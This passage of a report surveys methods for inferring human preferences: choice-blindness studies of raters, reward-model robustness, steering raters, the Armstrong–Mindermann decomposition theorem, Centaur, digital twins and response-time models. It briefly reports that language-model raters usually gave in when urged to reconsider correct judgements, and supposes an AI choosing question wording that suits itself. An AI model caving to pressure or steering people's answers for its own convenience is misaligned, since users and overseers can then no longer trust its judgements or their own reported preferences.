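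This works only if the AI understands what Mara is doing. An AI that assumed she was shopping just for Monday would wrongly conclude that she liked the ginger bag more than the mixed one. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption, since it treats a demonstration as something the person does in isolation.

Earlier research on optimal teaching studied how to pick examples so that a learner learns efficiently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that in an assistance game, efficient learning is instead a by-product of both players pursuing the reward. Mara teaches only when the lesson is worth what she gives up for it. If the mixed bag were worth 5 to her, she would take it and let the AI guess.

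Finding the best strategies for the game reduces to a single planning problem in which the robot tracks its own beliefs about the person's goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that even improved methods for solving this problem are too slow for a robot to use while it is helping someone. The paper gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, as Mara's choice on Monday does.

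Some evidence suggests that people change their behaviour to teach an AI. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm in it. These people were teaching the system how it ought to behave, which may differ from what they wanted for themselves. An AI would have to know which of the two a person was trying to convey.

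The game also assumes that Mara knows her own reward function. In the lapse story, her morning and evening lessons could contradict each other. If she is mistaken about what she wants, she will teach the wrong reward function.

### Whether people can report what they want

When Mara says she wants to stop eating biscuits, she is making a claim about what goes on inside her, but the AI observes only that she said it. Her remark is an output, like her reaching for the tin, and it is evidence about her preferences only if the AI assumes something about her honesty and accuracy. She could be dishonest, as in the liking story, or honest but wrong. If the AI could take her word for it, it would have one correct label for a part of the mechanism without seeing the mechanism.

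Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices, even in simple cases. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they instead cited nonexistent differences between the stockings.

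Johansson, Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and had people explain their choice. By Wu's account, people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and gave detailed and confident reasons for choices they had never made. In a later study of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers, so they evidently kept better track of their moral views than of which stranger's face they liked. Even so, some defended the opposite of the position they had just taken.

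These experiments cast more doubt on people's explanations than on their choices. The swap came after the choice, so the choice may have been sound, but people failed to grasp what they had chosen and why. If Mara tells an AI why she picked a certain biscuit, the AI should therefore give her explanation less weight than her pick.

Wu applied the same method to the comparisons that companies use to train AI systems. Fifty people, recruited online, each read 20 pairs of AI responses and selected the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected response on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, which mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and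 accurate.

Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. The reasons they gave in the other cases are more revealing than this total:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either in particular | 71 |

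Only the 42 cases in the third row clearly show people defending a choice they had not made. In the 69 cases above them, people may have written from memory without rereading, or noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine participants who had not objected to any of their swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. Wu thinks that why people didn't object is immaterial for training, because a company would record the same wrong answer either way. But it matters for an AI trying to learn from what people tell it, because someone who notices an error and says nothing still knows what she chose.

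Wu also suggests that the answers companies collect may be unstable. The experiment gives only weak support for this, because companies normally record the choice straight away and nobody swaps it afterwards. Testing whether people's choices are stable would require showing them the same pair twice, which Wu leaves to future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing answers only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But that could be because their tastes differed from those of the original raters, or because the responses were about equally good.

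Developers might not notice if many answers were wrong. Wu trained reward models, programs that learn to score responses from people's comparisons, after deliberately reversing some of the answers. Reversing 10% of them lowered the models' accuracy on new pairs by less than one percentage point. Reversing half of them removed all the information, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses then worked no better than picking one at random. Yet the scores of the picked responses still rose as the model had more responses to choose from, so the scores alone would have suggested steady improvement. Errors on close pairs did much more damage than errors on clear ones, and people are probably least sure of their answers on close pairs. These reward models were small by current standards, and it took about twice as many reversals to halve the larger model's signal as the smaller one's.

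Replacing human raters with AI raters creates its own problems. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, and nine of them almost always corrected the error. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

### How the question shapes the answer

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people often form their preferences while answering a question, rather than recalling ones they already had. If so, the wording of a question can affect the answer even when the person is honest and attentive, and for some questions the person may have had no preference before being asked.

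When the assumed planner is wrong, the usual remedy is to build a better model of how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to answer the way the model assumes.

Their participants compared short drives by a delivery van in a simple computer game. Each move cost a point, coins earned a point, reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Most training methods assume that people prefer the drive with more points in the part they see, which one can call the score rule. People might instead judge how good the driver's decisions were, counting how many points the moves gave up compared with the best possible ones. Under this decision rule, a van heading straight for the destination beats one that collects coins while driving away from it. Under the score rule, the coins win. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the decision rule the "regret"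 model, but there the loss comes from the driver's moves, not from an AI acting on a wrong reward function.)

They tried to steer people toward each rule by showing the relevant number beside each drive, by training people to calculate it, or by changing the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" For the score rule, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for the decision rule, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The table gives the share of answers that fit the intended rule, first for people who weren't steered and then for people who were.

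| Method | Steering toward the score rule | Steering toward the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, then questions about the same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then questions about a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In every experiment, the decision rule fitted unsteered answers better than the score rule did, so the usual assumption was already a poor one for this game. Displaying the number had a large effect, but nobody could do this in practice, because calculating the number requires the reward function the AI is trying to learn. Training is more practical, and its effect carried over to a new game except when people were trained on the decision rule. Those people also reported more difficulty concentrating. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but it worked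 only for the score rule. In a version of the game with an element of chance, none of the new questions had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved people toward a rule it was not meant to favour.

In every experiment except the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, who gave about 50 answers each. The significance tests treat those answers as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

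In most conditions, reward functions learned from the steered answers led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned from ordinary answers. The clearest exception was training on the score rule within the same game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to missing comparisons between drives that ended early and drives that did not, and the results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind.

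They maintain that their methods change how people express preferences but not the underlying reward function. This claim rests mainly on the study's design. They taught every participant the points for each object and excluded people who failed a comprehension test or made an obvious mistake, including 33 of the 60 in the experiment on wording. They also considered whether steering had merely helped people understand the points. If so, they argue, one group's answers should have fitted both rules best, but in the main experiments each group's answers best fitted the rule it had been steered toward. They concede that a small effect of this kind may remain.

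This argument is reasonable for a game in which the researchers supplied the rewards, but it has little bearing on preferences that people bring with them. Even in the game, people trained on the score rule rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7, against 6.3 for those trained on the decision rule, so some of them were following an instruction they didn't accept. There is no list of points to compare Mara's answers with. She might pick the evening with the biscuit if asked which of two evenings she enjoyed more, but the one without it if asked on which she decided better. An AI that relied on the first question would lean toward the liking story, and one that relied on the second would lean toward the lapse story. An AI that could choose the wording might also have a reason to prefer the question that made its job easier.

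Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that learners could deliberately collect both kinds of answer. In their example, the AI learns from one kind that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from the other that buying a ticket is a mistake. These are consistent because both follow from the same wish for money. Mara's two answers might conflict, and the AI would then have to decide which to act on.

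## Knowing everything a person would do

Experiments and questions only fill in more of a person's policy. Suppose the AI knows Mara's whole policy, so it can predict her perfectly and has nothing left to learn from watching her. Suppose it also stops assuming that she is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, since both assumptions ruled out the lapse story in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such an AI could not rule out any reward function, and argued that preferring simpler explanations would not help. Real AI models already predict some human choices fairly well, but they are a long way from knowing any individual's full policy.

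### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner turns *R* into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, including *R*.

For example, a reward function that values only stamp collecting is compatible with everything Mara does. If her planner produces her actual behaviour for every reward function, she will still eat biscuits in the evening and make resolutions in the morning under this one. Her policy rules out some planners, such as one that always makes her sit still, but it rules out no reward functions.

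More experiments could help with the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied, but they can't help here because the AI already knows how every experiment would turn out. Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. Here, the facts are about Mara's behaviour, and the "ought" is her reward function.

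The AI might still hope to act in a way that isn't too bad whatever Mara wants. A bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 limits how far it can succeed. If regret(π, *R*) is the return that a policy π loses under *R* compared with the best policy, then for any π that the AI itself might follow,

max over *R* of regret(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of regret(π′, *R*).

Under some reward function, the AI's policy has at least half the regret of the worst possible policy. This is because every reward function *R* has an opposite, −*R*, which reverses the sign of every reward. A policy's regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns under *R*, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

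Suppose the AI has to decide whether to lock Mara's tin tonight, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If it locks the tin and she wanted it open, the regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1 whatever she wanted. That is half the maximum and the lowest expected regret the AI can guarantee, and the coin toss uses nothing the AI knows about her.

A referee who reviewed Armstrong and Mindermann for a 2018 conference thought that this part added little to Everitt and colleagues, who studied a learner that sees a corrupted version of the reward. The criticism was reasonable, and the theorem alone is not very alarming. Similar "no free lunch" theorems throughout machine learning show that no method can learn anything without assumptions, and researchers generally get around them by assuming that simpler explanations are more likely. The more surprising claim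 is that this assumption doesn't solve the problem for preferences.

### Explanations that fit and explain nothing

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that they call degenerate. Each reproduces a person's policy exactly, in this case Mara's.

| Planner | Reward function | What Mara would be like | What an AI serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her actual policy from any reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless | Anything at all |
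| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, including the biscuit and the resolution | Leave all her habits alone |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does it | Stop her from doing whatever she is about to do |

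Under the indifferent and greedy decompositions, Mara never makes a mistake. Under the anti-greedy one, she never does anything else.

Any decomposition can also be reversed. The negative of a planner treats each reward function as the original planner would treat the negative of that function. Replacing both the planner and the reward function with their negatives therefore leaves the policy unchanged. In the lapse story, Mara wants to stop eating biscuits, and her planner chooses actions that fulfil that wish except when the tin is open. In the reversed version, she wants to go on eating them, and her planner chooses actions that frustrate that wish except when the tin is open. It makes her announce resolutions she doesn't want to keep and leave a key she would love to pick up, and she gets what she wants only when she eats the evening biscuit.

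People would find the reversed story ridiculous, but the AI can't use Mara's behavior to reject it, because everything she does is the same in both stories.

### Why simplicity does not help

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, compares the problem to one in physics. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as relativity predicts. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, but if they were wrong, their predictions would be just as good. Choosing wrongly between two reward functions that predict the same behaviour could matter, however, because an AI that maximised one might do very different things from an AI that maximised the other.

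A commenter on the post described two plausible-looking kinds of mistake. An AI might infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it and drinks it only because she can't wake up otherwise. It might equally infer that someone who has never tried heroin really wants it and is making a mistake by abstaining, because her full policy includes what she would do after trying it, and she would probably then act as though she wanted more. Both inferences treat some of a person's behaviour as error and the rest as evidence of what she wants.

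Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They compare the complexity of a decomposition with that of the policy itself.

You can turn a program for a decomposition into a program for the policy by adding one short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. You can also turn a program for the policy into a program for a degenerate decomposition by adding a few short instructions. The indifferent planner outputs this policy whatever the reward function. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest reward, and its reward function gives a reward of 1 to whatever this policy does. So the degenerate decompositions can't be much more complex than the policy, which means they are close to the simplest decompositions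 possible. This is the idea behind the paper's Proposition 7.

How short an account is depends on the programming language. In an invented language, the single character 0 could stand for the correct account of Mara's planner and preferences, while every other account takes millions of characters. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if rewriting any decomposition as one of the degenerate ones, or as its own reverse, never adds more than *c* to its length. A reasonable language is one for which *c* is "intuitively low enough". What makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open problem, but the vagueness matters less than it might seem, because in most ordinary languages the instructions for this rewriting need only a simple loop or a minus sign. A language that made the right answer very short would have the assumptions about Mara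 built into it.

The size of *c* affects what the proposition proves. Suppose Mara's policy takes a billion bits to describe and *c* is 300 bits. The degenerate decompositions are then within 300 bits of the simplest one. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so an explanation 300 bits shorter than its rivals would still be overwhelmingly more probable, even though 300 bits is a tiny fraction of a billion. The referee made a related complaint about the submitted draft, which placed the degenerate decompositions among a set of simplest ones whose size grew exponentially with the constant. Proposition 7 therefore shows that the degenerate decompositions are serious competitors, but to show that they beat the sensible one, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible one to be complex.

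The result is stronger for the reversed decomposition. A program that picks the largest number is about the same length as one that picks the smallest, and a reward for stopping takes about as much space to write down as a penalty. Simplicity therefore gives an AI almost no reason to favor Mara's actual preferences over their exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One could count a program's running time as well as its length. The greedy decomposition then looks slow, because it has to run Mara's policy once for every action she might take, but a slightly longer program can detect this and run the policy only once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent decomposition, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the other two. One could instead require the planner and the reward function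 to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three, but not a mixture in which, say, Mara is indifferent in the evenings and, in the mornings, wants exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most proposals of this last kind come from a wish to get around the theorem rather than from a principled view of what planners and rewards are like.

### Whether the sensible explanation is complex

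Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition reasonable if it fits human judgements about what is rational. They conjecture that a reasonable decomposition is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments, because formally defining "reasonable" would come close to solving the whole problem.

One argument is that a sensible decomposition has to include a lot of information about a person's biases. For instance, researchers found that looking at the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that a sensible decomposition is complex, but much of the complexity could come from the policy, which already specifies exactly how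 much she would pay in every case.

Their better argument is that someone who knew the whole policy would still have to make many choices about which acts to count as mistakes. People make these choices differently. In a 1984 study by Miller, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. How someone divides Mara's policy into preferences and mistakes would therefore depend partly on their culture, their personality and what they had just been asked.

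Nobody has measured how much information this is. If it means choosing one of a thousand complete sets of standards, ten bits would be enough, and the sensible decomposition might still beat the degenerate ones. If people make thousands of separate judgements that don't follow from any general rule, specifying them would take thousands of bits. This seems more likely, given how much people's judgements vary with the details of a case.

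Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. They offer this as an indication, not a proof. One referee had called the draft's version of the conjecture a strong and unjustified assumption, but found their explanation convincing after reading their reply. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

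### The information argument

Armstrong gave a shorter version of the argument in 2021. He starts from the premise that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy. A calculation can't produce information that wasn't in its inputs or instructions, so nobody can deduce her biases and preferences from the policy alone. The extra information has to come from normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what a person values or which of her acts are mistakes.

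The argument holds if its premise is true, but the premise essentially restates the conjecture. A reader also objected that human behaviour contains an enormous amount of information, most of it irrelevant to what people want. Mara's policy specifies which hand she uses to open the tin and how she would pronounce the name of every town in Peru. When we say that she likes biscuits or wants to stop eating them, we are simplifying her behaviour, and a simplification usually contains less information than the original.

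The answer in the same discussion was that "humans are always fully rational and always take the action they want to" explains all of human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. This is the greedy decomposition in words. It needs no list of biases because it puts the whole policy, including the towns in Peru, into the reward function. An AI looking for the simplest complete explanation would therefore have no reason to consider one in which people make mistakes.

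But the objector wasn't asking for a complete explanation, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. A better answer is that the total amount of information doesn't matter. Whether the liking story or the lapse story is true is a single bit. Mara's policy contains far more information than that, but it can still lack that bit, just as a library of a million books may not contain a particular phone number. The argument depends only on how much an AI would need to be told about Mara's preferences once it knew everything she would do. So it doesn't require preferences to be more complicated than behaviour, and it applies to rough descriptions of what people want as well as to complete ones.

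### Hockey, evolution and asking her

A commenter on *Learning human preferences* objected from the opposite direction, arguing that attributing goals to people makes it easier to describe what they do. In a hockey game, for example, the teams switch sides at the start of the second period. A description that separates what each team is trying to do from how it plays only has to change the net each team is shooting at. A description that doesn't attribute goals to the teams would have to list all the moves again in mirror image. The commenter also pointed out that dividing a program into modules takes very little extra code and often makes the program much shorter. If the notion of preferences helps people predict behavior, it will probably help an AI too.

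This is a good argument that the shortest program for predicting a person would contain something like goals, but it does not show that the degenerate decompositions are longer. The indifferent planner can contain that same program, so if using goals makes the program shorter, it makes the planner shorter too. Armstrong replied that the division that makes a mechanism simplest is unlikely to be the one that best separates preferences from everything else.

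Hockey also makes the problem look easier than it is, because anyone who knows the rules knows what the teams want. Suppose Mara moves to a flat where the biscuits are in a glass jar. An AI could predict her evenings more simply by tracking one thing, such as a pull toward any biscuits she can see. That pull is a preference in the liking story and a weakness in the lapse story, but tracking it shortens the predictions equally in both. Armstrong did concede that the useful divisions might match the human ones, and said the question was worth investigating empirically.

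Another reply is that biases make sense, at least in the conditions in which humans evolved. Thinking takes time and effort, so a quick rule of thumb may be the best use of a limited brain. If that were generally true, an AI could infer a lot about the human planner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could work in theory, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they say is certainly false. Mara's fondness for sugar would have served her ancestors well, but we can't infer much from it about whether she wants to give up biscuits.

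The AI could use Mara's own judgment of her mistakes. Her full policy includes what she would say about them if she knew all the facts and had a month to think, which is much better evidence than a casual remark. But it also includes what she would say after a month with a persuasive nutritionist or a persuasive confectioner, or if someone asked her the same questions in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the simple use of people's own assessments because these vary so much with how the issue is put to them. Someone has to choose which of Mara's possible reflections should count. Many people would agree on some of these choices, such as excluding answers given under hypnosis, but their agreement isn't part of Mara's policy.

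### How well AI models predict people's choices

No AI has anyone's full policy, but researchers have recently trained models on human behaviour at a much larger scale than before. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments. These contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as memorising letters and choosing between slot machines or between lotteries.

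The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. At each step, the model read the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, then assigned a probability to each possible next choice. The table converts the average scores into a typical probability for the choice the participant made.

| Model | Typical probability given to the participant's actual choice |
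|---|---|
| Centaur | 64% |
| Llama without the extra training | 56% |
| Models that psychologists had designed for each task | 57% |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model. It also did better than the original Llama on tasks missing from Centaur's training data, including a familiar task with a new story, a choice between three slot machines when the training data had no tasks with exactly three, and a logical reasoning test.

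This range is impressive, but the form of prediction is limited. Centaur mostly predicts a person's next choice in a task after reading their earlier choices in the same task. Binz and colleagues also let it play some tasks alone, feeding its own choices back to it, and found that its scores and strategies were distributed much like a human population's. That doesn't show that it could simulate a particular person. They acknowledge that their data largely neglects individual differences and comes mostly from people in rich Western countries.

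Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur uses the description of the task. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it had done best, and it still predicted people better than the specialised models did on all four. On two of the tasks, it did so even when given only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice.

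In another test, they replaced the instructions with an order to press the same key every time. They argued that Centaur should then have predicted that key throughout, but it again predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models did. This test is less convincing, because the record that followed showed a participant plainly not obeying the order, so a good predictor ought to have ignored it. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original instructions than without them, so it does make some use of them. But a habit of repeating choices is only a small part of a policy, and a model that relied on such habits might fail when someone's situation changed in a way that mattered to them.

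The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, as the University of Bristol reported in *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object to calling Centaur a model of the mind, and see it as a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including behaviour that no human shows, such as remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur is an attempt at what this report calls black-box knowledge, and its success wouldn't establish anything about the mechanism behind the behaviour.

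### Simulating one person

Digital twins are closer to what an AI serving Mara would need. A digital twin is a model, usually a language model given a person's earlier answers, that is built to answer new questions as she would. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews about their lives. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. A score of 1 means that a twin predicted a person's answers as well as she reproduced them herself two weeks later. Twins given only demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.74. In economic games, where people make choices involving money, the interview twins scored 0.66.

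When the twins had survey answers as well as interviews, their score on the poll rose only to 0.86. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al.) takes this as a sign that the benefit of extra data begins to level off once a model has enough from a given domain. If so, longer interviews alone won't produce anything like a full policy.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They used twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other characteristics. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and gave the twins the same studies. Earlier tests had raised the worry that the language model's training data included published results, which was less likely here because many of the questions were new.

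The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
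|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, with no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points better than random answers, which get 63%. Knowing hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by less than two percentage points over knowing nothing about her, and didn't improve it significantly over knowing her demographics. The correlations show that the twins picked up a little about each individual. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.2 to the one between height and intelligence.

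Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across the questions that one person answered. A model can do well on that measure by predicting the popular answers, since most people agree with some statements and disagree with others. Popular answers give little information about how Mara differs from her neighbours, which an AI would need to serve her in particular.

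Language models predict groups better than individuals. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects across 70 experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. Someone planning a public health campaign could use such a prediction even if it was wrong about most individuals. All of these results depend on the underlying language model, so newer models may predict individuals better too.

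One of the five distortions that Peng and colleagues found in the twins, hyper-rationality, is a particular problem for learning preferences. The twins behaved more rationally than the people they were supposed to imitate. A twin of Mara with this distortion might keep her morning resolution every evening. An AI that studied the twin instead of Mara would then miss the times she breaks it, which make her preferences hard to infer.

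### What better prediction would leave undecided

Better models could remove all of these errors without showing what people want. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to give high probabilities to the choices people made, and its score doesn't depend on why they made them.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explanation that people can read. In one experiment, participants judged which of two products was better, based on ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. By looking at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not, the researchers found that people mix the two considerations. A rule revised to reflect this fitted the data about as well as Centaur.

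So a good predictor can help researchers find a simple account of how people choose, but that account doesn't show whether counting ratings is a mistake. A participant who counted them might have been careless about the experts' reliability, might have reasonably saved herself effort, or might like products that many people approve of. An AI shopping for her would need to determine which. It should correct for her carelessness in the first case, do the weighing for her in the second, and buy the popular product in the third.

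With Mara's full policy, the AI would know that if it locked the tin at noon, she would leave the key alone that evening. It would also know whether she would complain at nine o'clock and whether she would thank it at breakfast. If she would do both, the AI would still have to decide which reaction to act on.

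## Response times, gaze and brain signals

Mara might take a biscuit the moment the lid comes off, or she might stand over the tin for ten seconds and then take the same one. A list of her choices wouldn't show the difference, but an AI that times her would detect it. That AI has grey-box access, because it sees her behaviour and also a trace of the process behind it. Other traces include where she looks, how wide her pupils are and which parts of her brain are active.

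To infer preferences from a trace, the AI needs a model that links the two. Mara's ten-second pause over the tin could mean that eating and abstaining are worth about the same to her, that she was fighting a craving, or that she was thinking about work. Without a model that links pauses to preferences, the pause is just more behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate decompositions can account for it. An indifferent planner that produces all her choices whatever she wants can also produce all her pauses.

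### Why a fast choice suggests a strong preference

People decide faster when their options are further apart in value. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites experiments that found this pattern in choices between colours, between gambles, and between money now and money later. The pattern even appears when people judge which of two numbers is larger.

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, represents a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero and moves at a steady rate, called the drift, with random noise added. The person picks one option if the tally reaches an upper threshold first, and the other if it reaches a lower threshold first. Researchers who use the model to learn preferences commonly set the drift equal to the difference in value between the two options.

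Suppose the thresholds are at +1 and −1, the difference in value is *v*, and the variance of the noise grows by 1 every second. Then

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*v*)),

average response time = tanh(*v*) / *v* seconds,

where tanh(*v*) is the probability of choosing the better option minus the probability of choosing the worse one.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average response time |
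|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 s |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 s |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 s |

The middle column gives the chances for a Boltzmann-rational person with β equal to 2. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the drift-diffusion model reduces to the usual model of comparisons if one ignores response times.

Response times help most when a preference is strong. With a difference of 3, Mara would pick the worse option about once in 400 choices, and with a difference of 6, about once in 160,000. An AI that watched her make fifty choices would probably see no errors in either case, so it couldn't tell the two apart from the choices alone. But she would take twice as long to choose with a difference of 3. For weak preferences the choices are more useful, since a rise in the difference from 0 to 0.5 changes the choices a lot and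 the times very little.

A simple formula combines choices and response times. The noise averages out to zero, so the tally's average finishing point equals the drift multiplied by the average time. The finishing point is +1 or −1, depending on the choice. The drift, which represents the difference in value, is therefore the average choice divided by the average time. If Mara picks one option 95% of the time, her average choice is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and if she takes 0.6 seconds on average, the difference in value is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds an estimation method on this ratio, which also plays a part in many other models of decision-making.

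The formula assumes that the AI knows where the thresholds are. If Mara waits for twice as much evidence as the AI assumes before she chooses, the formula gives half the true difference. This matters little if she is equally cautious about everything, because the estimated strengths of her preferences are still right relative to one another. It matters more if she takes extra care over some questions, because the formula then underestimates those preferences relative to the rest.

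Time spent reading also causes errors. Suppose Mara spends the first half second of each choice only reading the labels. The formula then gives 1.2 for a true difference of 3 and 0.32 for a true difference of 0.5, so a preference six times as strong as another looks less than four times as strong. Extended versions of the model include reading time, but the AI then has to estimate it.

### When response times reveal what choices cannot

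Choices reveal how strong a preference is only if the AI knows the form of the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that if the AI knows nothing about the noise, it can't infer even the direction of a preference from choices.

In one example, a person repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. Her appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. When she feels cautious, the lottery is worth up to 0.83 less to her than the sure payment, and when she feels bold, it is worth up to 2.31 more. She picks the lottery 40% of the time, but on average it is worth about 0.05 more to her than the sure payment. An analyst who assumed that this variation was symmetric would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

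The theorem that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues published in 2021 shows how response times can take the place of such an assumption. In their model, the difference in value between two options varies from occasion to occasion around an average, and the person's preference is the sign of that average. On each occasion she picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment, and she is faster when the difference is larger. Let *p* be the probability that she picks *x* over *y*, and let *F*x(*t*) and *F*y(*t*) be the shares of her *x* choices and *y* choices that take no longer than *t*. If

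(1 − *p*) · *F*y(*t*) ≤ *p* · *F*x(*t*) for every time *t*,

then she likes *x* at least as much as *y*, whatever the shape of the noise. If the inequality is also strict at some time, she strictly prefers *x*.

One sorts Mara's choices from fastest to slowest and keeps a running count of each option. If *x* is never behind *y*, she prefers *x*. The table shows two ways she might eat on 60 evenings out of 100.

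| Decisions made within | First pattern: ate | First pattern: abstained | Second pattern: ate | Second pattern: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 35 | 18 | 25 | 32 |
| 4 seconds | 50 | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In the first pattern, eating is ahead at every time in the table. If it is also ahead at the times in between, the theorem shows that she prefers to eat. In the second pattern, many of her fastest decisions are to abstain. She may strongly prefer to abstain on those evenings and only mildly prefer a biscuit on the others, in which case abstaining could have the higher average value. The theorem therefore doesn't show which she prefers. It is also inconclusive for the lottery, because the fastest choices there favour the lottery, so the analyst avoids the mistake.

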